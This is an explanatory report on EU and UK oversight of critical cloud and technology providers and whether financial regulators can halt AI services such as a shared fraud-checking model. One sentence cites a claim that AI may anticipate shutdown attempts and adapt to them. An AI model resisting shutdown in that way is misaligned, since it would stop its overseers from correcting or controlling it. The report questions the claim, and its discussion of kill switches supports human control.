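# Financial regulators' oversight of critical cloud and technology providers, and whether it equips them to halt AI services

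## Why financial regulators began to oversee technology companies

Critical third-party oversight is financial regulators' direct supervision of companies that supply technology and other essential services to banks, insurers and markets. Most of these suppliers are not financial firms, and until recently financial regulators had little or no authority over them. The European Union extended regulators' authority to them through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave similar powers to the Bank of England, to the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets and protects customers. Banks now buy AI from or through some of the same suppliers, so both laws are also relevant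 to AI.

"Operational resilience", the phrase in DORA's title, means the ability to keep important services running through a breakdown or to restore them quickly. This is separate from having enough capital, because even a solvent bank cannot make payments while its payment system is down.

### Rented computers and rented models

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network instead of owning them. A bank that does this runs its programs in a data centre owned by a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and pays for what it uses. Regulators call such an outside supplier a third party, and they call what it sells information and communication technology (ICT).

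Firms use most of the strongest AI models over a network. A model is a very large file of numbers that needs specialised chips to run, and its developer often keeps the file. A bank's software sends a request, such as the details of a payment with an instruction to look for signs of fraud, and receives an answer. Whoever runs the model can therefore alter it, slow it down or cut it off without touching anything at the bank. If anyone may download a model, however, a bank can run its own copy, which no supplier can switch off remotely. Chinese developers often allow such downloads, while American models typically require access through their vendors, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

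Many firms end up with the same few suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. Data centres are very expensive, so size brings costs down. A big supplier can afford security staff that a mid-sized insurer cannot. Once a firm has written its programs around one company's tools, moving them is slow. Each firm may be choosing sensibly, and may even be safer as a result. The European Central Bank (ECB) accepts that outsourcing can support resilience, since large providers may have privileged access to advanced AI and the expertise to protect their clients with it. But it also finds that much of euro area banks' ICT outsourcing is concentrated with a few companies outside the EU, as EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports. Regulators use the term "concentration" when many firms depend on very few suppliers, so that one fault can reach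 them all.

Europe's reliance on foreign technology providers also raises geopolitical concerns. SUERF's *Cyber risk and bank supervision* cites the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, which described a heavy reliance on non-EU companies for cloud services. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, has since warned that the concentration of leading AI providers outside the EU exposes it to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks".

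Suppose that several banks use the same AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited human direction, to check payments for fraud. The agent examines each outgoing payment, then releases it, holds it or passes it to a member of staff. To do this, it calls a model that one AI developer trained. The banks access the model through one cloud provider, which runs it in its data centres and bills them for using it.

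The case has three layers: the bank, the cloud provider and the AI developer. Each bank has a contract with the cloud provider but may have none with the AI developer. If an update to the model makes it start holding legitimate payments, every bank in the group is affected at the same time, but each at first sees only its own customers' complaints.

ECB research published on 18 November 2026 found that banks were using AI more for fraud detection and credit scoring, and that they relied on a concentrated group of model and cloud suppliers. The researchers added that shared technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a fault in a shared model could affect both a bank that uses it only to summarise loan files and banks that use it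 to check payments.

### Supervising the customer instead of the supplier

Under the older approach, regulators used their authority over financial entities (the banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and other firms they supervise) to govern how those entities bought technology. A bank had to vet a supplier before signing a contract, include rights such as those to information, to audit and to leave, and plan for the supplier's failure. If the supplier fell short, the regulator could take action against the bank, and the bank could rely on its contract with the supplier.

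That approach can change banks' behaviour considerably. After the ECB tested banks' cyber defences, their payments to outside providers fell by about 50%, while their spending on services from within their own groups rose by 23.9%. The number of critical systems no longer supported by their makers fell by 41.2%. The ECB had imposed no fines and published no results for individual banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), so scrutiny was apparently enough. Still, the change was in the banks' buying, not in any supplier's conduct. And although a bank can bring much of its IT back in house, very few could train a substitute for a leading AI model.

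The approach also did not show how many firms relied on the same provider. In the fraud-checking case, each bank knows its own contracts but not how many of its competitors call the same model. A supervisor who reviews the banks one at a time may also miss the overlap, particularly if some of them are in other countries. Finding it requires combining contract data from the whole sector, which a single firm does not have and has little reason to collect.

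Banks also have little bargaining power, because even a large bank is one customer among many for a company that sells worldwide on standard terms. A bank can complain or leave, but leaving will probably hurt it more than the supplier. It cannot make a global cloud company rearrange its data centres or change the way it tests updates. It also doesn't help much if a regulator presses banks one by one to leave, since they may all move to the same remaining rival.

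The weakness became very visible in October 2025, when a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). Both laws had already been enacted by then.

### Two laws on different timetables

In the EU, banks and payment firms have had to report major incidents since 2018 under a payment services directive that predates DORA, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). These authorities (ESAs) are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and for markets (ESMA). The EU adopted DORA on 14 December 2022, and it began to apply a little over two years later. It covers twenty kinds of financial entity, including crypto-asset firms, and puts them under one set of rules for reporting incidents.

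Two parts of DORA address the gap. First, every financial entity must keep and report a register of information, which lists its technology contracts. Together, the registers give the authorities a view of the whole sector that no single bank has. Second, the ESAs use the registers to identify the providers on which the sector most depends. Their formal decision to place a company under direct oversight is called designation, and a designated company is called a critical provider.

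The UK Parliament passed its Act in 2023, the three regulators finalised their detailed rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury made its first designations on 10 July 2026, with effect from 13 July, so the rules bound no suppliers for their first eighteen months.

The EU had named 19 companies for oversight by the time the UK named its first four, although the British law is broader on paper. It can cover suppliers of any kind, while the EU's DORA covers only technology suppliers. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises both suppliers and their customers, describes the UK regime as a move beyond the traditional model, from supervising how firms manage their outsourcing to overseeing some suppliers directly. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained the reason for the change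 in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), saying that when thousands of companies rely on a few suppliers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

### How often suppliers cause the trouble

DORA has also produced the first broad count of such failures. It defines a major incident as one with a high adverse impact on the systems that support a financial entity's critical or important functions. The entity must notify its competent authority (the national or EU supervisor with binding powers over it) within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then submit a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report, including the cause, within a month after that.

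The European Supervisory Authorities counted 3,383 major incidents for 2025 and traced 29% of them, or roughly 980, to a third party's failure.

That 29% can include incidents that began at other financial entities or infrastructure operators, as well as at cloud companies, because the ESAs' "third party" covers all of them. On 27 February 2025 a storage fault took T2, the central banks' own system for large euro payments, out of service for about ten hours. Reports about the outage caused a visible spike in the monthly figures, and many of them are presumably counted in the third-party share. Some reports about the Iberian power cut that April may well be counted there too.

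The ESAs also count each affected firm's report separately, so if one bad model update seriously disrupted six of the banks in the fraud-checking case, it would appear in the statistics as six major incidents. Small banks in the same group often share a supplier, and the ESAs observe that a single failure there can generate dozens of reports. On the other hand, the ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. They give no figure for incidents that began at a critical provider, but they hope to get closer to one by comparing the incident reports with the registers of contracts.

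The ECB issued its warning on 16 November 2026. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ECB's half-yearly review of financial stability, reports that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks started with third-party providers, according to EconoTimes. The ESAs' figure of 29% covers the whole EU financial sector, including pension funds and crowdfunding sites, so the two figures are compatible. The ECB also seems to define "cyber incident" broadly enough to include malfunctions and mistakes, since malicious acts made up a relatively small share of the major incidents. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, repeated the concern in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), listing "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the things that amplify operational risk.

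Most of these incidents did little harm. Almost 60% of the major incidents in 2025 affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and fewer than 18% affected other financial firms. The ECB finds that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in euro area banking. However, about 8% of the incidents in the ESAs' data reached more than ten countries, which makes them hard for a supervisor in any one country to manage. The argument for overseeing suppliers therefore rests more on the risk of a large failure at a supplier that nearly everyone shares than on how often suppliers fail. That is a reasonable basis for regulation, but such a failure has not happened yet, so neither regime has had to deal with one.

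### The bank still answers for its suppliers

Both laws leave responsibility with the customer. Under Article 28 of DORA, financial entities remain fully responsible for their own legal obligations when they buy ICT services. In Britain, the FCA tells firms that they "remain responsible" for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for a failure. It adds that designation is not the same as authorisation, the licence a bank needs before it may trade. In the fraud-checking case, even if the cloud provider were designated, every bank would still have to satisfy itself that the agent works, decide what to do if it suddenly becomes unavailable, and put things right with customers whose payments it blocked.

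Direct oversight is thus a fairly narrow addition to the old approach. The FCA describes the British version as limited to the resilience of the services that a provider supplies to UK financial firms. The aim is to keep those services running. AI can present a regulator with a different sort of problem. The model behind the fraud-checking agent might begin to release payments to criminals, at every bank that uses it, and a regulator might want it off within the hour. Or the AI developer might withdraw the model, by choice or on a foreign government's orders, for reasons unrelated to payments, and the regulator might want it left on until the banks have a replacement. Does overseeing a provider equip a regulator to stop its AI services, or to keep others from stopping them?

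## What a coarse halt of an AI service is

A halt is a decision to stop all or part of an AI service at short notice. It can be as small as removing one permission from one agent or as large as switching off a company. A bank therefore learns very little from the word "halt" unless it also knows what stops, who receives the order, how fast it takes effect, how long it lasts and who decides.

A halt can stop a company's whole service, a single model, one version of that model, one function such as fraud checking, or one kind of action such as freezing an account. Who receives the order limits what it can achieve. A cloud provider can cut off a bank, but it may not know which of the bank's requests are fraud checks and which are loan summaries. The bank knows, but it can't stop the model for anyone else. An order to suspend one function therefore usually has to go to the banks, while an order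 to suspend a model everywhere has to go to whoever runs it.

The effect of a halt depends on how quickly it takes effect and how long it lasts. A bank could probably manage without its fraud-checking agent for an hour on a Sunday night, but less easily for three days when employers are paying salaries. The bank, the AI developer, a regulator or a government may decide to halt the service. The US president, Donald Trump, temporarily banned foreigners from using Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI developer Anthropic, according to AInauten's *Global cooperation needed to tackle AI threats, says Bank of England governor*, a brief summary of a news report. If the summary is right, that halt applied to users by nationality, regardless of what they used the model for.

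### From one permission to a whole provider

Suppose that the banks in the fraud-checking case have also given the agent the power to freeze accounts, and that after an update to the model it starts freezing those of honest customers. At least five halts are possible, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| Halt | What stops | What carries on | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent's power to freeze accounts | One kind of action | Payment checks, with staff deciding on freezes | Each bank |
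| Return to the previous model version | The new version | Every use, on the older version | The AI developer or cloud provider, or the banks if they can choose versions |
| Suspend the model for fraud checks | One function | Loan summaries, customer service and other uses | Each bank |
| Suspend the model for all banks | Every use of the model in banking | Its use outside banking, and other models | The AI developer or cloud provider |
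| Switch off the provider | All of its services, for everyone | Only what runs elsewhere | The provider |

Blocking the freezes, going back a version and suspending fraud checks are targeted halts. Suspending the model for all banks is a coarse halt because it stops every use of the model for many users at once. Switching off the provider is also a coarse halt, but the damage depends on which provider it is. Switching off the AI developer cuts the banks off from its models on every cloud that offers them, while switching off the cloud provider also cuts them off from computers and storage that have nothing to do with AI.

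Going back a version will sometimes cause little disruption, but the older version must still be available and must not share the fault, and banks may have little say in whether it happens. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. The consortium's members come from finance, technology companies and universities and meet with the Bank and the FCA, and the minutes caution that their views are not official policy. A hurried repair can also cause new harm. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor, gives the example of the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024.

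A narrow halt is useful only if it targets the fault. Blocking the freezes would achieve little if the same update had also made the agent release payments to criminals. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a procedure that the Consortium's members have suggested for firms. A firm would identify the type of failure, look for its signals, establish the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and then apply controls prepared in advance. That seems sensible, but each step takes time, and a fault in a shared model may require several banks to pool their evidence.

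### Outages, wind-downs and trading halts

An outage can look the same to a bank as a coarse halt, because the agent stops answering in both cases. But nobody chose the outage, and engineers are already trying to end it, whereas whoever orders a halt can give warning, exempt some users and set conditions for the restart. A bank's preparations for an outage will still mostly work for a halt, and past outages are probably the best guide to the harm a halt would cause.

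Consortium members observed in June that disruption could spread within minutes of a provider's outage, while errors shared by many firms may build up gradually and become visible only when someone compares the firms. A regulator that ordered a coarse halt to stop such errors could cause the same rapid disruption as an outage.

A wind-down gives users time to leave. If an AI developer gives several months' notice before retiring an old model, a bank can test a replacement and move its work across. The service ends as completely as in a halt, but users can avoid most of the harm.

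A trading halt stops a market under rules known in advance. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. Exchanges commonly reopen with an auction, which sets a trading price from the waiting orders. Investors cannot sell during the pause, but they still own their shares and know roughly when trading will resume. Users of a halted AI model cannot be as sure when it will return, because waiting does not fix the fault. Before the restart, somebody must show that the fault is gone or accept the risk that it remains.

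### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Finance does have a precise kill switch. EU rules, which the UK has kept in its own law, require a "kill functionality" of investment firms that trade by algorithm, using computer programs to decide when and how to send orders. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. ESMA (2017) considers the function essential to managing risk and keeping markets orderly, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

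Trading venues must have a similar function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the FCA reproduces in its handbook, requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in certain cases, including when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself, and when the venue or its competent authority has started a suspension. A public authority's decision can therefore already trigger a kill function, but that function cancels a batch of orders, and the trading program may still be running.

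The function works well because each order is separate and has a known owner. Cancelling an order before it executes usually leaves the firm roughly where it was, unless the order was meant to offset another risk. Other firms keep trading. A firm that cancels its own orders also bears much of the cost and knows what it is giving up.

None of this is easy to apply to a shared model, where one request may be a fraud check and the next a loan summary for a different bank. If the fraud check is suspended, the bank must still release the payment unchecked, hold it, or pass it to someone else to examine. Whoever suspends the model also disrupts firms whose business they may hardly know.

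Labels might solve part of the problem. If banks marked each request with its purpose, much as trading firms must be able to trace each order, a provider could suspend fraud checks without suspending loan summaries. The banks, cloud providers and AI developers would have to agree on the labels and use them honestly, and each bank would still need another way to check payments for fraud.

### Weighing the harm

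An example with invented figures shows how to choose between halts. Ten banks suspect that their shared model has begun to release payments to criminals, and the AI developer no longer offers the previous version. Investigators estimate a 60% chance that the fault is real. If it is, criminals are taking £2 million an hour, so the expected loss from leaving the model on is £1.2 million an hour (0.6 × £2 million).

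If the banks stop using the model for fraud checks, they fall back on older filters and on staff, which costs them £0.5 million an hour in delays and missed fraud. If the cloud provider suspends the model for all ten banks, the banks bear that cost and also lose the uses that work properly, such as customer service and loan processing, which are worth another £1.5 million an hour.

| Choice | Expected loss from the fault, per hour | Cost of the halt, per hour | Total, per hour |
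|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | £1.2 million | £0 | £1.2 million |
| Suspend it for fraud checks | £0 | £0.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Suspend it for all ten banks | £0 | £2.0 million | £2.0 million |

Suspending fraud checks costs the least. The coarse halt is worse than doing nothing, and would break even only if the fault were certain. In general, a halt that fully removes the fault is better than leaving the model on when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the fault is real, L is the hourly loss if it is, and C is the hourly cost of the halt.

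A delay can change which option is better. Suppose the banks need four hours to take fraud checks off the model, each in its own systems, while the cloud provider can cut them all off immediately. Waiting would cost £4.8 million (4 × £1.2 million), while a coarse halt over the same four hours would cost £8 million, so the banks should still wait. But if criminals were taking £5 million an hour, the expected loss would be £3 million an hour and waiting would cost £12 million. It would then be better to suspend the model for all ten banks at once and restore its other uses as soon as the banks had moved their fraud checks elsewhere.

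The decision-maker therefore needs to know how likely the fault is, how much harm it does per hour, what else the banks use the model for and how long each halt would take to carry out. C depends largely on substitutability, which is how quickly and completely users can move to another provider or to a manual process. The AI developer may understand the fault best, while the banks know what else a halt would stop, so nobody is likely to have all of these facts when an incident begins.

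Real cases would be messier. C normally rises as unchecked payments pile up and staff tire. Some harms are hard to express in pounds, such as a customer being unable to pay for medicine. The fault may also affect some uses that look sound, which would strengthen the case for a coarse halt.

Much of the scepticism about AI kill switches amounts to a belief that C is large. Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, contrasts them with the circuit breakers that suspend trading. He argues in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off", because other systems depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption. Some Consortium members raised the same worry in February, giving the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system but impedes payments across the whole financial system. Neither source quantifies the harm. Daníelsson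 adds that AI may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them, though it is hard to see how the fraud-checking agent could stop a bank from withdrawing its access to the payment system.

### What recent proposals would stop

The best-known proposal from a financial authority would stop trading, not the AI models themselves. Breeden said in June 2026 that the Bank of England's work on simulated markets could explore whether guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches are needed to limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. Seers (2026) nevertheless reported the speech as a change of position, after years of officials insisting that existing frameworks were enough. A market-wide trading halt would not stop a faulty fraud-checking agent, because payments would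 continue.

Another idea is to cut AI agents off from payment networks. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that if agents come to rely on networks such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing their access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Agents would face a separate, more restrictive set of rules, and people would keep their current financial freedom. The post's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale seems too strong, because an agent that breaks into computer networks may not need a payment account of its own. The method also suits an agent that spends money for a customer better than one that works inside a bank, where withdrawing access could stop the bank's own payments.

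The Consortium's members have mostly discussed narrower controls. In February some thought firms might need predefined circuit breakers for particular high-risk systems. In June one member suggested kill switches for AI agents that drive consumers' behaviour at scale, for instance by prompting many people to move their savings at once. Such agents may run on customers' phones and belong to companies outside finance, so a bank could not stop them by switching off its own systems.

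On 30 September 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for rigorous testing of AI models, before and after release, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, uses the term "kill switch", but in the passages in Ingham (2026) Bailey does not say which system anyone should be able to stop, or who should have the power to do it. He thinks formal regulation may come in time but is the wrong place to start.

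International guidance concentrates on how financial firms manage their own AI. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on 12 practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). They include board oversight, model selection and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB released the guidance in October (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026), but its decisions are not binding.

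Some banks may not be ready to carry out even a narrow halt. When Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34% chose kill-switch protocols. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* gets its 72% by adding the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Respondents were picking their bank's weakest area, so neither the 34% nor the 72% measures how many banks lack a working switch.

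Members of the UK Parliament made the broadest of the proposals. They tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could give a minister last-resort powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that run in them, during an AI emergency. When A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* appeared, the government had not endorsed the amendment and the House had not yet considered it. Shutting down a data centre would be about as coarse as a halt can get. A minister would give the order, and banks would be among the many users affected.

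## How a provider is judged critical, and where AI developers stand

Financial regulators have no direct authority over a technology company until it is designated as critical. In the fraud-checking case, they might therefore be able to question the cloud provider but not the AI developer whose update caused the trouble. To choose which companies to designate, the EU's ESAs start from contract data and numerical thresholds, while the UK Treasury judges how a provider's failure would affect the financial system.

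### The EU's thresholds

Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria for judging a provider critical: how much a large operational failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important the financial entities that rely on it are, how much they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily it could be replaced. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair an entity's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence. Checking payments for fraud would probably count, but summarising loan files probably would not.

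The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. The first step is a numerical filter that counts only services supporting critical or important functions.

| What the ESAs measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Financial entities that use the provider | At least 10% of the entities in one category, such as banks or insurers |
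| Assets of those entities | At least 10% of the category's total assets |
| Systemically important banks among the users | One global bank, or three others, or one other with a score above 3,000 |
| Other systemic entities among the users | One trading venue, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three entities of other kinds |
| Difficulty of replacing the provider | For at least 10% of the entities in one category, no alternative has the capacity, or moving would be highly difficult |

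A bank is systemically important if its failure would damage the wider financial system. Supervisors class a few banks as globally important and score others on their importance in their home country. The scores of all banks in a country add up to 10,000, so a bank that scores above 3,000 dominates its national market.

A provider has to meet every threshold in the table to be judged critical. Read literally, this leaves out a company that serves only banks, even if all of them depend on it. Such a company would also need a systemic customer of another kind, such as a clearing house, or three insurers that supervisors regard as systemic.

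The two 10% shares can also produce odd results. In a category of 1,000 banks, the 60 largest might hold half of the assets and use one AI developer's model for critical functions. The developer would pass on assets but fail on numbers, because 60 banks are only 6% of the category. If big banks adopt AI first, the share of banks using a developer's model could lag behind the category's real dependence on it for some time. The opposite can happen in a small category, where two customers out of 15 would be enough to pass on numbers.

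In the second step, the ESAs use their judgement to assess the providers that pass the filter. They consider how badly the loss of the service would disrupt its users, whether those users depend on one another, and whether the service is critical to their work. They also look at whether real alternatives exist and how far the provider depends on shared subcontractors.

Most of the data comes from the registers of information, though the ESAs may also use other data they hold. They use the most recent data available during the year of the assessment or, where applicable, what they had by the end of the previous year. A company they provisionally judge critical receives a notice and has six weeks to dispute the assessment in a reasoned statement, but it has no veto. The ESAs then decide jointly, on a recommendation from the Oversight Forum, a committee that includes the ESAs and national supervisors.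 ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes this sequence for the first round, in which competent authorities across the EU helped with the assessments.

Article 31 exempts four kinds of supplier from designation: financial entities that sell technology to other financial entities, companies that serve only their own corporate group, suppliers already under central banks' oversight of payment systems, and suppliers that work in a single member state for financial entities active only there. None of these exemptions would cover a global AI developer, but a large bank that built its own fraud model and sold it to rivals would be exempt.

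### The UK's judgement

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the company's services to finance "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The section sets no percentage thresholds, and the Treasury may consider the services individually or together.

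In forming that opinion, the Treasury must weigh two factors. One is how material the company's services are to activities essential to the UK economy, the stability of the financial system or public confidence in that system. It does not matter who carries out those activities or where. The other is the number and type of financial firms the company serves. The Act does not list substitutability, although the Treasury could hardly judge the effect of a failure without considering what firms would use instead.

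The word "could" sets a fairly low threshold, and the reference to confidence lowers it further. A provider's failure need not endanger any bank's solvency. The threshold might be met if customers of several large banks could not pay their bills for two days and began to move their money elsewhere.

The process usually takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. It is likely to begin with a recommendation from one of the UK regulators. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company, and the letter starts a three-month period. The Act requires the Treasury to consult all three regulators, give the company reasonable time to respond in writing, and take its response into account.

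Both tests pick out companies that finance would struggle to do without, so designation tends to give regulators authority over the companies whose complete shutdown would do the most damage. A service that keeps running but gives wrong answers fits the tests less clearly. Still, DORA's first criterion includes the quality of financial services, and a "failure in" a service under the UK Act could presumably include a model releasing payments to criminals.

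### Who is on the lists

The ESAs named 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. The UK Treasury named four cloud companies with effect from 13 July 2026 and added five more suppliers on 17 November. Grouped by their main business, the companies are:

| Main business | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
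| IT services and business software | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Telecoms and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, Interxion (Digital Realty), Orange | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, London Stock Exchange Group | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Only five companies are on both lists. The EU's list is longer and contains more general suppliers, such as telecoms operators and IT consultancies. Outside cloud computing, the UK has so far chosen companies with a more specialised role in finance. The asset manager BlackRock, for example, supplies other institutions with its investment platform, Aladdin. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the number of designations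 to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

DORA requires the ESAs to update their list every year, but on 3 December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still listed the 19 providers named in November 2025 as current.

A designation applies to a single legal entity, which may be only one part of a worldwide group. The UK's four designated cloud providers are Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The November round included an American company, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc., as well as British ones such as Form3 UK Limited.

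Which legal entity a regulator designates as critical could limit what it achieves. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, point out that the EU's list includes some EU subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The subsidiary that signs contracts with European banks may not employ the engineers who decide when to update a model. The ESAs assess a provider's whole group together, which helps them judge its importance but does not extend their control to those engineers.

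UK oversight is further limited to a provider's systemic services to the financial sector and excludes its wider operations, as HM Treasury explains. If a cloud company sells banks both storage and access to AI models, and only a storage failure could threaten the financial system, oversight should cover the storage but not the models. A cloud company can therefore be on the list without UK regulators overseeing the AI it sells.

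### No specialist AI developer yet

OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as selling cloud services, so a designated company can belong to the same group as an AI developer. The gap in coverage is clearest for specialist developers, which may sell models directly to a bank or through another company's cloud.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, Business Quarter reports. Marc Andries, the ESAs' joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, and the ESAs announced no new designation at the conference. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports the officials' message as a sign that DORA could "eventually" reach these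 companies.

DORA allows a provider to apply for designation rather than wait for the ESAs to choose it. A Council of the EU document on the law's technical standards refers to rules on what information the application must contain. The ESAs have six months to decide, using the same criteria as for any other provider. Applying may appeal to an AI developer that would rather deal with one overseer than answer similar questions from hundreds of banks, and it might reassure some customers. But the developer would have to accept inspections and pay fees towards the cost of its oversight.

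In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. It also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make recommendations.

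The government's reply made no commitment on AI. Lucy Rigby, then the responsible Treasury minister, wrote that officials were gathering evidence on "a number of potential designations" and that the first decisions should come in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" and said she could not understand the delay. The committee published the replies on 16 April as its *7th Special Report* (2026).

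In the Bank of England's separate reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would pose risks to financial stability. Breeden added that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

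The Treasury made its first decisions in 2026, as promised, but with less than a month of the year left, it has met only the cloud part of the committee's request. The committee welcomed the July designations as a start and suggested that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). This suggestion is softer than the January request because it has no deadline.

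### Testing the AI developer in the fraud-checking case

Suppose again that ten banks use the agent. If they were the AI developer's only financial customers, it would fail the first step of the EU's test. The EU has thousands of banks, so a 10% share would mean several hundred. Only banks that use the developer's models for critical or important functions would count, so a bank that uses a chatbot to draft emails probably would not. The developer could still qualify through another category, for instance if enough clearing houses relied on it.

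A popular AI developer could quite easily meet the thresholds for important customers. One globally important bank would be enough on the banking side, as would one systemic exchange outside banking that uses the model for a critical function.

Substitutability is harder to judge. Several developers sell models that can check payments for signs of fraud, and a bank may be able to switch between them with a small change to its software. But the new model may make different mistakes, so the bank would have to test it on past payments, adjust the agent's instructions and perhaps satisfy its own risk managers before relying on it. The move might count as "highly difficult" if that takes six months, but probably not if the bank already keeps a second model tested and ready.

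The calculation also counts financial entities one at a time. A rival developer may have enough chips to take on any one of the ten banks, but not all ten at once. The European Commission's formula does not clearly distinguish between those situations, although the ESAs could consider the difference in the second step, when they look at the effect of losing the service. For an AI developer that supplies much of the sector, whether a rival could take on all its customers at once may matter more than how hard it is to move one.

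The UK Treasury could reach a different answer with the same facts because it needs no minimum number of banks. Ten might be enough if they included the country's largest and their customers could not make payments without the agent. In the earlier example, however, the banks could return to older filters and staff at a cost of £0.5 million an hour, which would hardly threaten the financial system. The answer would change if the banks dismissed the staff and retired the filters, even if they bought nothing more from the developer.

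This makes the UK's test more responsive than the EU's to what a model does, but less predictable. A developer that knows its customers can estimate when it will pass 10% of a category under the EU's test, but it cannot calculate when the Treasury will consider it a threat to confidence.

### When banks reach the model through a cloud provider

Under DORA, the ESAs may be able to designate the AI developer even if no bank has a contract with it. Article 31 covers both direct reliance and reliance through subcontractors, and the European Commission's regulation provides for the ESAs to assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. One of the regulation's criteria for the second step refers to a service "provided ultimately" by the same provider.

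That wording matters when the same model is available on several clouds. Suppose three cloud providers each sell the developer's model to a different 6% of EU banks for critical functions. Together, 18% of EU banks would rely on the developer, although no single cloud provider's sales of the model would reach 10%. An assessment of the developer itself would show the full dependence if the banks' registers identify whose model they use.

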